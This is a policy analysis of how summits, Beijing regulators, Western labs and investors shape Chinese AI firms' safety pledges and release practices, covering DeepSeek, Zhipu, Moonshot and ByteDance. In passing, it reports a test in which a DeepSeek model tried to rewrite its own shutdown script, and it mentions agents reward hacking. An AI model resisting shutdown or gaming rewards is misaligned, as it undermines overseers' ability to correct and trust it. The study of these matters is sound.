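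The evidence suggests that Zhipu was already inclined to sign the Seoul summit commitments. The summit gave it an occasion to make a formal promise, but little that the company did in the following two years can be traced to that promise.

### Which signatories kept the promise

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of the frameworks that companies have published. Around the end of 2025, the list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included 12 frameworks from the 20 signatories, all from the 17 companies outside China. The three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published none, as Elmgren and colleagues had also found in October.

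Three non-Chinese signatories also had no framework on METR's list: Mistral of France, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates and the American company Inflection. Inflection's co-founder, Reid Hoffman, had said in the Seoul announcement that he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France. In total, five of the 17 non-Chinese companies fell short in some way, compared with all three Chinese ones.

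The table shows how little a company's summit record reveals about what it later published.

| Company | On the Bletchley attendee list | Signed the Seoul Commitments | Latest evidence of a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | No | None by June 2026 |
| Tencent | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Zhipu | No | May 2024 | None by June 2026 |
| MiniMax | No | February 2025 | None by about the end of 2025 |
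| 01.AI | No | February 2025 | None by about the end of 2025 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Policy summary published on 3 December 2026 |

MiniMax has since partly moved towards what it promised. When it launched its M4 model on 3 December 2026, it said it would release the weights only after internal and third-party safety evaluations, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026), an entry in a software directory. It also reduced some of the public version's hacking abilities and reserved a separate edition for approved security researchers. These restrictions are real but apply to only one model. A framework would also specify which test results would stop a release.

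There is less to report about 01.AI. The most recent evidence is that METR lists it among the companies without a framework.

The missing frameworks suggest that summits have little influence over Chinese companies. Companies faced no visible penalty for missing the Paris deadline, and once they had received publicity for signing, they had little reason to do the harder work of writing a framework. They may have taken CAICT's request for details of their safety work more seriously. The reader who disputed Elmgren and colleagues' account says that DeepSeek and other major companies disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the December pledge. But CAICT's request was also easier to meet, because describing a safety team takes less effort and carries less commercial risk than naming the point at which a company would stop.

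### Did safety statements fade after Paris?

The later summits allow a rough test because they focused less on severe risks. If summits drive what Chinese companies say, the companies should have said less about those risks afterwards.

The summits' names reflect the change of emphasis. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit, and India an AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Concordia AI found that the Paris statement mainly promoted AI development and that the summit produced no concrete safety protocols like those from Bletchley and Seoul.

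China's government became more involved as the summits moved away from safety. It sent a vice minister to Bletchley and later sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to Paris as Xi Jinping's special representative. China also signed the Paris statement, which the United States and Britain did not sign.

Companies were much less prominent in Paris. The main Chinese launch there was the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network meant to be China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Concordia AI lists universities, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks as founding members, but no AI companies. The association's founding document nonetheless went further than the summit did. Elmgren and colleagues report that it called for early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

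The clearest contribution by Chinese companies to the Paris summit was the late signatures from MiniMax and 01.AI. It is unclear whether either company sent anyone to the meeting, or which Chinese AI companies, if any, took part in the New Delhi summit.

Chinese companies stopped signing. METR's list had the same three Chinese companies at the end of 2025 as in February. The international-exposure explanation predicts this, because companies had joined when a summit gave them a reason to and stopped when it no longer did.

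Chinese companies still made safety statements in general. Several reported on their domestic pledge in July 2025, and the strongest statements came in the second half of 2026, when Zhipu and MiniMax delayed releasing model weights and DeepSeek published its policy. Chinese companies were tightening their public limits at a time when, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line.

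This is fairly strong evidence against the view that Chinese companies make safety statements mainly because a summit is coming, but weaker evidence against foreign influence in general. Companies can use a summit text as a model long after the meeting ends. AI systems also became much more capable in 2026, which gave companies a reason to discuss risk regardless of diplomacy.

### How close DeepSeek came to the Seoul requirements

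DeepSeek's policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, the company compares a new model with its competitors' models and assigns it to one of three levels, as Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains:

- **L1:** The model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can release it after the applicable safety evaluation.
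- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but trails the best models that companies keep on their own servers. DeepSeek must check it against red lines and apply strict safeguards.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats those leading models. DeepSeek will release the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

An internal ethics committee of at least seven people must approve any release of weights at L2 or above. DeepSeek also tests models it plans to release openly without the filters it uses on its own service, because those filters are not included in the download. It does not release a model if the risk is unacceptable.

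Much of this matches the Seoul commitments, including the red lines, the procedure for approaching them and the commitment not to release. But DeepSeek promises only to stop a release, whereas the Seoul text also covers stopping development. The levels are also relative, so if a competitor releases a more dangerous open model, DeepSeek's next model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer.

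DeepSeek published the policy almost ten months after the New Delhi summit but less than three months after TC260's Framework 3.0, which warned about open models, so the timing does not suggest that a summit prompted it. Test results from Concordia AI may also have played a part. About a week before the policy came out, Concordia reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). But a company would probably need more than a week to set up a committee and write a 12-page policy.

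The summits may still have influenced the content of DeepSeek's policy through Chinese organisations, without the company signing a foreign pledge. According to the same article, the policy refers to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI had attended the Bletchley summit, and its founder, Brian Tse, welcomed the Seoul Commitments in the official announcement and said he looked forward to working with developers on them. Elmgren and colleagues say the first version of the framework, from July 2025, builds on global best practices.

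## Did the Chinese AI Safety Commitments of December 2024 come from Seoul or from Beijing?

Much of the wording in the December 2024 pledge came from abroad, most likely from the Seoul summit. Beijing decided that there would be a pledge and what it would leave out, and was probably the reason most of the companies signed. The pledge is therefore better evidence of what CAICT, the ministry think tank behind it, had been reading than of what the 17 companies believed.

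### Who wrote it and who signed

The pledge doesn't name an author. AIIA launched it on 24 December 2024, but AIIA and CAICT are hard to tell apart. Yu Xiaohui heads CAICT and is also AIIA's secretary-general, according to a CAICT announcement reposted by Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site. A former MIIT vice minister chairs the alliance's strategic committee, as SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) notes. (SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standards.)

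AIIA had 1,439 member organisations by early 2026, so the 17 signatories were a small and oddly mixed selection. Nine of them build well-known large models: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The other eight include two state-owned telecoms companies, China Mobile and an arm of China Telecom, as well as the cybersecurity company 360 and the payments company Ant. Of the remaining four, SenseTime and Megvii are best known for facial recognition, iFlytek for speech recognition and Fourth Paradigm for business software.

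The Seoul summit seems unlikely to have prompted China Mobile to make safety commitments. The signatories look more like companies that already deal with MIIT, which also oversees telecoms, than companies trying to build a reputation abroad.

Signing doesn't seem to have been compulsory, since Moonshot and StepFun, another model developer, didn't sign. But their absence doesn't prove they were unconcerned about safety. In July 2025, a StepFun co-founder, Zhu Yibo, signed a much stronger warning than anything in the pledge. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that he joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in signing the statement, which said that future AI may deceive people and escape their control.

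### What the companies promised

In plain words, the six commitments are:

1. Put someone in charge of AI safety, set up a specialist team and manage risks from development through to use.
2. Have experts attack each model to find its faults before releasing or updating it.
3. Protect training data from tampering, and business secrets and users' data from leaks.
4. Test the security of the hardware and software that AI runs on, and plan for incidents.
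5. Tell the public what a model can do, where it is suitable and what its limits and risks are.
6. Study the risks of newer systems, such as agents and robots, and share the findings.

The text never mentions weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks or catastrophe. Its closest reference to loss of control is in the sixth commitment, which mentions "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots alongside bias and discrimination.

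### How the text compares with Seoul's

| Subject | Seoul Commitments, May 2024 | Chinese pledge, December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | Name a leader and set up specialist teams | Borrowed and made more specific |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external testing for "severe and novel threats" | Expert testing before release, with a focus on reasoning and on fields such as healthcare and finance | Borrowed, with a different target |
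| Transparency | Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Report capabilities, limitations and suitable fields | Borrowed almost word for word |
| Research | Prioritise research on risks to society | Study risks in frontier uses, including agents and robots | Borrowed and updated |
| Public benefit | Help address "the world's greatest challenges" | Help address "the most pressing challenges faced by society" | Borrowed |
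| Thresholds | Define intolerable risk, explain the choice and give examples | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" | Mostly dropped |
| Stopping | Don't develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't keep risk below the threshold | Nothing | Dropped |
| Published framework | Due by the Paris summit | Disclose safety measures, with no deadline | Dropped |
| Outside scrutiny | Consider third-party tests and reward outsiders who report flaws | Accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" | Mostly dropped |
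| AI-generated content | Help users recognise it | Nothing | Dropped |
| Data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Protect training data, user data and the systems that run AI | Added, apart from general cybersecurity |
| Open source | Nothing specific | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" | Added |

The line about public benefit is the best evidence of copying. Both the Chinese pledge and the list of good practices near the start of the Seoul text end with a promise that AI will help solve society's problems, which a safety pledge has no obvious need to include. The Chinese wording of the 2025 version also mentions developing and deploying AI systems to help with the challenges society faces, so the similarity wasn't created in translation. The Seoul list closely follows promises that American companies made at the White House in July 2023, so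 the Chinese drafters may have worked from either of these foreign documents.

The red-teaming pledge is weaker evidence of Seoul's influence. CAICT had published results from its own safety tests of large models in April 2024, a month before Seoul, so it didn't need to get the idea of testing from the summit. The tests also differ in purpose, since the Seoul text has testers look for severe threats, while the Chinese signatories promise to check that a model reasons reliably when used in a hospital or a bank. Such checks make sense for a ministry that wants factories and hospitals to adopt AI.

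The lack of red lines probably reflects Chinese policy. As Singer suggests, they didn't suit a government that wanted to be seen encouraging AI. It would also have been strange to ask China Mobile or Ant to commit to red lines that their models were never likely to reach. The "realistic" baselines in the pledge are a weak substitute. The Chinese phrase means something like "baselines that fit actual needs", but each company decides what its needs are, and the pledge doesn't specify what happens when a model falls short.

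Other omissions may have practical explanations. Chinese authorities were already writing standards for labelling AI-generated content, so a voluntary promise to label it would have added little. The Chinese pledge also never mentions government, although the Seoul text refers to home governments several times. Mentioning it may have been unnecessary because a ministry's think tank was collecting the companies' answers.

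The additions fit the interests of both the Chinese state and the signatories. Chinese regulators had long been concerned about data leaks and insecure infrastructure, which telecoms and cybersecurity companies deal with routinely. The open-source clause suited DeepSeek and Alibaba, which give away their model weights. The clause doesn't say which measures are appropriate, so neither company had to change its release policy.

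### Singer's case for Seoul

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace concludes that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese pledge, because the two share promises and phrases. He says the drafters worded the pledge in "Party-speak" to give it Chinese roots, much as Beijing had launched its own initiative before signing the Bletchley Declaration.

The layout of the text supports this reading, since it roughly resembles foreign content with a Chinese introduction added. Most of the official language is in the preamble, which promises to use "high-level safety and security measures to support high-quality development", a familiar Party formula. The preamble also says that AI should be "people-centered" and follow the principle of "AI for good". Both phrases were in the opening lines of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, which came out three months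 earlier and says its purpose is to carry out Xi's governance initiative. Most of the promises that resemble Seoul's come after the preamble.

One weakness of the argument is that almost any evidence fits it, since similar wording counts as borrowing and different wording counts as translation into Party language. But the comparison with Bletchley can be checked, because there the domestic project came before the international signature. Singer is probably right about where the text came from, but was too hopeful that a similar sequence would follow at the Paris summit, with more Chinese companies joining the Seoul list. MiniMax and 01.AI did join, ten days after Singer's article appeared, but for most signatories the domestic pledge replaced the Seoul Commitments.

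### Colville's case for political control

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, argued in a reply to Singer that the signatories used familiar words in a different sense, to mean keeping AI within the Party's political limits.

Colville's main evidence is a set of standards that the CAC released in March 2025 and that took effect that November. They require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. The questions must cover 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the standards. The project had been under way since February 2024, so all 17 would have known about it when they signed the pledge.

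Colville also asked three of the companies' models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models recommended none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes but also promoted the official line.

All this is good evidence of what a company must do to sell a chatbot in China, but weaker evidence about the pledge, which does not cover socialist values, forbidden topics or other political content. The pledge includes tests of understanding, reasoning and decision-making in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, where the obvious worry is a model that gives a wrong diagnosis or bad legal advice. The companies would also have gained little by volunteering to do what the CAC already required.

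CAICT's follow-up is also evidence that the commitments came from Seoul, since the OpenAI and Anthropic policies that CAICT presented to the signatories as examples have nothing to do with Party censorship.

Even the CAC's list of risks covers more than politics, as Colville acknowledges. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a 2024 predecessor of the standard and found more than 30 risks in it. Some, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, would be familiar to regulators anywhere. Others concern how a model should answer questions about Chinese history and the political system.

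Colville's argument works better as a warning about compliance. Since the pledge doesn't define *anquan* or specify what red-teaming should look for, a company could present its 2,000 political questions as proof that it had kept the pledge. That might even have been acceptable, since "content safety" was originally one of the three categories in CAICT's tests. A July 2026 study cited by the advocacy group HRIC (2026) found that political requirements are increasingly built into China's technical standards for generative AI.

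Singer mostly explains where the commitments' wording came from, and Colville mostly explains what a Chinese company might do while claiming to follow them. Neither shows that the companies themselves took the idea from Seoul. If CAICT borrowed it instead, a company could have signed without reading the Seoul text.

### What the dates suggest

The pledge came seven months after the Seoul summit, five months after the Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight, and about seven weeks before the Paris summit. Each of these events could partly explain it.

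If the drafters copied from the Seoul commitments, the Chinese pledge depended on them, but Seoul doesn't explain why the pledge came only in December. The Third Plenum gave every body with a role in AI a reason to show the leadership some work on safety. TC260 had published its framework in September, and MIIT may have wanted a project of its own. Concordia AI reports that MIIT set up an AI standards committee, with a working group on safety and governance, in the same month as the pledge.

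The Paris summit best explains why the pledge came in late December. CAICT was presumably preparing for the summit, because it helped found the China AI Safety and Development Association, which made its debut there. The pledge appeared in English as well as Chinese. But CAICT set a deadline of 15 March for details of the companies' safety work, almost five weeks after the summit. If the aim had been only to impress foreigners there, CAICT would have wanted those details sooner.

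CAICT does seem to have had a foreign audience in mind as well as a domestic one. In the 2025 version, the Chinese preamble calls self-discipline a key to winning the trust of society (社会信任), while the English preamble directly below it refers to the trust of "the international community". The announcement, reposted by Secrss, also says China "actively promoted" voluntary commitments among leading AI companies, which gives the state credit for getting them to sign.

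According to China Daily, the 17 companies' commitments gained recognition abroad when the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by Bengio, highlighted them.

### The second round, in July 2025

CAICT presented the new version on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, together with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and another government think tank. The first five commitments stayed the same. A new seventh commitment commits companies to taking part in international discussions of AI safety, sharing good practice and helping the public learn about AI.

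The revised sixth commitment calls for assessing how people might abuse AI in "high-risk scenarios", but doesn't define them. At the same event Yu, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so CAICT may have had such weapons in mind. The drafters also removed the references to agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements". The changes made the pledge somewhat stronger on misuse but removed its only hint of loss of control. That fits the medium-to-low priority CAICT gave loss of control a few months later.

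The revision was published at a Chinese conference, with no foreign summit near that date. It carried the name of the association launched in Paris, which the Chinese government probably backs mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The new commitment on international cooperation therefore looks like part of China's diplomacy, and there is no sign that companies asked for it.

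DeepSeek's absence from this round, which Elmgren and colleagues found notable, probably means little. CAICT names no companies in its text and presents the framework as an initiative of the association's members, which are universities, laboratories and think tanks. Concordia AI also found five new companies on the commitments' website, in addition to the original 17, with no mention of DeepSeek or any other company leaving.

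Of the five new signatories, Honor and Vivo make phones, ZTE makes telecoms equipment, and Sangfor and Qi An-Xin sell cybersecurity products. None is known for building the most powerful models, and Moonshot and StepFun still had not signed. The pledge was spreading through the industries around MIIT, as the domestic-signal explanation predicts.

### From frontier risks to agents

In early February 2026, AIIA again led a set of safety commitments, this time on AI agents, which 13 Chinese companies signed. These commitments were probably not a response to the authorities' alarm over OpenClaw, an agent program that had spread quickly in China, although Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* mentions them in its account of the program. A vulnerability database run by MIIT issued an early warning about OpenClaw on 5 February, and the warnings that reached the general public came in March.

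AIIA had been working on agents for some time. The 2024 pledge mentioned them, and in July 2025 CAICT published a report on the safety of agents that run on users' devices, according to City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025). The immediate prompt may have been AIIA's annual meeting on 3 February. SESEC reports that an MIIT official told the meeting that the industry should strengthen its self-regulation, and that Yu named self-discipline as one of the alliance's priorities for the year. The New Delhi summit was about two weeks away, but no earlier summit had produced a pledge on agents for AIIA to copy.

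More agreements followed. In July 2026, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's cloud business and 27 other companies signed a pact on how AI agents handle personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). A different body, the China Internet Association, organised this pact. In November, CAICT and 19 other founding organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, released a convention on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen.

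ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the convention's eight measures. About half aim to grow the market, for example by making different companies' agents work together and bringing agents into manufacturing. The others deal with trust, cybersecurity, internal management and users' privacy. None mentions loss of control or a point at which a company would stop.

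This later convention gives some idea of what CAICT and the companies write when they aren't working from a foreign text. It reads like industrial policy with a section on security. The comparison is imperfect because a convention on agents has a narrower subject than a general safety pledge, but it strengthens Singer's case that the 2024 pledge took its promises about frontier research and model limitations from abroad.

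### Have the companies kept their promises?

CAICT gathered information from the signatories in 2025 and published summaries of 43 practices for carrying out the original six commitments. Concordia AI called the summaries relatively generic and found little in them about what any particular company does. The summaries show that companies answered the ministry's think tank, but outsiders can't use them to check whether DeepSeek or Tencent tests its models properly.

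CAICT's own tests could eventually fill the gap. In February 2026 it expanded its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. But as Concordia AI points out, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these new areas. CAICT has also usually published results without naming the companies, so a signatory can do badly without the public knowing.

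Companies publish little themselves. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine models had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Seven of the nine developers had signed the pledge.

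These figures show that a company can disclose little and remain a signatory in good standing, but they don't prove that the seven broke the pledge. It commits them to testing models before release and describing risks to the public. It doesn't require them to publish test results, and they may have run tests in private. Many of the models also came out before December 2024.

The Future of Life Institute has also been unimpressed by Chinese signatories. But its July 2026 index gave failing grades to xAI and Mistral, which had both signed in Seoul, as well as to DeepSeek, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Signing the more demanding Seoul text did not guarantee better conduct.

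Companies have shown a few signs of acting on the first commitment, which calls for safety teams. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department, nearly two years after the company promised to have safety specialists (it may well have had some before). DeepSeek went further in December 2026 with its policy on releasing model weights, which includes an ethics committee and a promise to hold a model back. The Chinese pledge had asked for something like the committee. The Seoul text also included a promise to hold a model back, but the Chinese drafters left that part out.

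## Do Western laboratories and foreign investors shape what Chinese firms say?

Western laboratories have probably influenced how Chinese companies handle dangerous models more than whether those companies act at all. There is much less evidence that investors matter. Foreign ratings clearly list what critics want from the companies, but most companies have not replied.

### What Zhipu did with GLM-5.3

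On 14 August 2026 Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It would use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (杨, 2026) reports that the Chinese announcement gave much the same reason, saying Zhipu wanted to limit the model's potential for attack as far as possible while keeping its value for defence.

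The delay applied only to the weights. Subscribers to Zhipu's coding plan could use the model on the company's servers the same day. Axios also describes a tiered programme that let only selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. This programme presumably covered hacking work, not everyday programming.

Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" during post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Zhipu had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws. The company hadn't planned for the model to get so much better at exploiting them too.

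The model card includes these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: developing attacks on real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869, with six hours for each | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was slightly better than the American models at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into attacks. However, Anthropic and OpenAI run their models on their own servers and can restrict them at any time. Among the other open-weight models in Zhipu's comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored highest on ExploitBench, at 32.2%. Releasing GLM-5.3's weights would therefore make freely available a much stronger hacking tool than any of those models.

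Zhipu published a lot about what GLM-5.3 could do and very little about the safety work. 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, reports that Zhipu had worked with Tsinghua University, the security company Qi An Xin, a Tencent security team and others to look for flaws in real software. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects and had begun reporting them to China's national vulnerability databases. But this work on other people's software didn't test whether GLM-5.3 was safe to release. The model card has no results from the two-week evaluation, so outsiders can't tell what the testers looked for or whether Zhipu changed anything as a result.

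### What happened when the weights came out

Zhipu released the weights on schedule on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) describes the new licence, which lets people run the model themselves, modify it and use it commercially. Organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion need a security review before offering the model as a service.

That condition would apply to a company like Microsoft, but not to a criminal gang that downloaded the weights. It does more to protect Zhipu's hosting business than to prevent hacking. On launch day, Zhipu had acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. The model card later showed more than 410,000 downloads in a month.

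The delay may also have had commercial benefits, because for two weeks anyone who wanted to use GLM-5.3 had to go through Zhipu or one of its partners. A gap of this length isn't unusual. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. While the GLM-5.3 weights were on hold, Zhipu released those of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a standard open licence.

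Still, Zhipu had not treated its previous flagship, GLM-5.2, this way. CAISI lists that model as open-weight from its first day, 16 June. The company also said it had added the two weeks specifically for a safety evaluation. It probably did have a safety concern, but could address it without giving up much.

### How far Zhipu followed American practice

Anthropic and OpenAI had already restricted models with strong hacking skills. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser. Both American companies require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, so that defenders can repair their software before attackers have the same tools.

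Zhipu used the same idea when it gave security partners special access and presented the model as helpful to defenders. It was clearly watching Anthropic, because it said in its Chinese announcement that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at reviewing code for flaws.

The American registration rules have no end date, whereas Zhipu's restrictions lasted two weeks, which is little time for defenders to fix thousands of flaws. A longer delay would have hurt Zhipu because its reputation depends on free downloads, while Anthropic and OpenAI can restrict access and still sell their models.

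American practice wasn't purely voluntary either. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. A Chinese manager could have concluded that a model with strong hacking skills attracts government intervention, and that a company does better to act before the government does.

Direct criticism from an American competitor made no visible difference. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. Zhipu had announced its delay three days earlier, so the warning can't have caused it, and Zhipu didn't extend the delay afterwards.

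### Was Beijing behind the delay?

Four weeks before the launch, Xi Jinping had given a speech calling for measures to prevent loss of control. But the speech also encouraged open source, and Zhipu was worried about people using its model to hack, not about the model escaping human control.

A meeting at the Commerce Ministry is a more plausible domestic influence. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, Reuters reported nine days before Xi's speech that the ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release. Zhipu therefore knew, weeks before it launched GLM-5.3, that officials were considering much harsher restrictions than a short delay.

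A company in that position might want to prove it could manage its own releases. But if officials wanted to limit overseas access, a two-week delay achieved almost nothing, because anyone abroad could download the weights on 28 August. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* also concludes that officials did not see the open release of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 as an unacceptable risk.

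Zhipu most likely found that its model was better at hacking than planned and borrowed a procedure that American laboratories had already made familiar. The ministry's interest may have made managers more cautious, but the company itself seems to have chosen the two-week limit and the free release that followed.

### Why Moonshot reduced its model's hacking skills

Moonshot went further than Zhipu in one respect, by trying to make the model itself less dangerous. On 24 October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and practice tasks, while keeping its general coding skills. It explained that it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

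K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. The reduction was modest, and K3.1 Pro still did better than the model it replaced. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

The timing seems to point to Beijing. Eight days earlier, China had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. It covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through an online service, so it matters most to companies like Moonshot that give their weights away.

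However, the published draft rules did not prompt Moonshot to filter its training data. The finished model was ready eight days after the draft appeared, so the filtering must have started earlier. The draft could have influenced how Moonshot presented the filtering, and news of the ministry's meeting in July may have given the company some warning.

Foreign influences may also have shaped what Moonshot said. British and American government testers had examined Kimi K3's hacking skills in July. It did not manage to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. The result was reassuring about K3, but the testing also gave Moonshot reason to expect that foreign governments would test its next model for the same ability.

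Moonshot's promise not to extend the "absolute frontier" depends on what other companies have released, so it allows more dangerous models as competitors improve. In December, DeepSeek similarly based its risk levels on the strongest open and closed models. Moonshot had signed neither the Seoul Commitments nor the Chinese pledge, so a company evidently did not have to sign a pledge before taking this kind of step.

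### What ByteDance's new department was for

ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, set up a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness on 13 October 2026. Its work includes preventing risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). (This is separate from the "AI data and safety" department in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), which mostly handles training data.)

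The name is the best evidence of copying. "Alignment" is the usual Western term for making AI systems act as people intend, and OpenAI calls its policy on dangerous capabilities the Preparedness Framework. ByteDance could have taken the word "preparedness" directly from OpenAI. But CAICT, the ministry think tank behind the Chinese pledge, had already referred ByteDance and the other signatories to that framework in early 2025.

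ByteDance may also have chosen the name to help with recruitment. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed announced ten research positions in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, and promised the safety team computing power comparable to that of the teams building its best models. Researchers in California already know what alignment and preparedness teams do, so ByteDance had good reason to use those terms whatever its motive for creating the department.

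Seed's own explanation was that safety and alignment would determine whether companies could deploy models at scale. That makes sense for a company moving from chatbots to agents, because an agent with access to someone's files can delete them, which is worse than giving a bad answer.

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and other government bodies issued guidance requiring AI agents to stay within the permissions users give them and leave the final say to users. It also called for attack detection and third-party testing. The responsibilities of ByteDance Seed's safety department overlap with these requirements, but 郑, in *字节Seed单设安全部门*, argues that domestic regulation alone doesn't explain the reorganisation. The article presents Anthropic's policy, which requires stronger protections as models become more capable, as one example for ByteDance to follow.

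ByteDance has not disclosed whether the department can delay a release. Much of the department's staff came from an existing responsible-AI team, so some of the change may be a new name and reporting line. Its responsibility for weapons risks is harder to explain as a response to Chinese rules on AI agents, which mostly cover permissions and security. That responsibility more closely resembles Western safety policies, although TC260 had warned about the same weapons a year earlier.

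### How a Western journal influenced DeepSeek

DeepSeek published its first detailed safety evaluation in September 2025, in a paper on its R1 model in the British journal *Nature*. DeepSeek warned that users could trick the model into giving dangerous answers and that further training could weaken the safeguards in the public version. *Nature*'s news team reported that DeepSeek had added information about safety after comments from the journal's reviewers.

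In this rare case, a Western institution asked a Chinese company for more information on safety and received it. DeepSeek wanted the prestige of publication, and the reviewers had a say in whether it would be published. The Seoul summit had no similar way to make companies follow through on what they had signed.

The example has limits, because a model's makers can satisfy reviewers by describing risks without promising to withhold anything. DeepSeek made that promise only in December 2026, when it published its policy on releasing weights. In the meantime, it had also disclosed some technical safety work. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 on how the company reduces reward hacking, in which agents earn a high score without properly doing the task.

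### Have investors asked for safety statements?

Foreign investors could influence Chinese companies by making safety testing a condition of funding, voting as shareholders or refusing to buy shares in a company that seemed reckless. Reports on the measures at Zhipu, Moonshot and ByteDance describe security, product and regulatory reasons, and none mentions a request from an investor. Investors usually make such requests in private, so some may have gone unreported, but the investor explanation lacks the kind of evidence that exists for *Nature*'s reviewers.

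Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave them new shareholders and a duty to disclose risks. That duty explains some warnings even if the companies aren't concerned about catastrophe. A listing document would normally cover US export controls and Chinese regulation, because either could reduce revenue. A specific account of how the company's own models might help someone build a weapon would be more voluntary.

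Even a detailed warning would say little about investor pressure, because companies write listing documents before most shareholders buy in.

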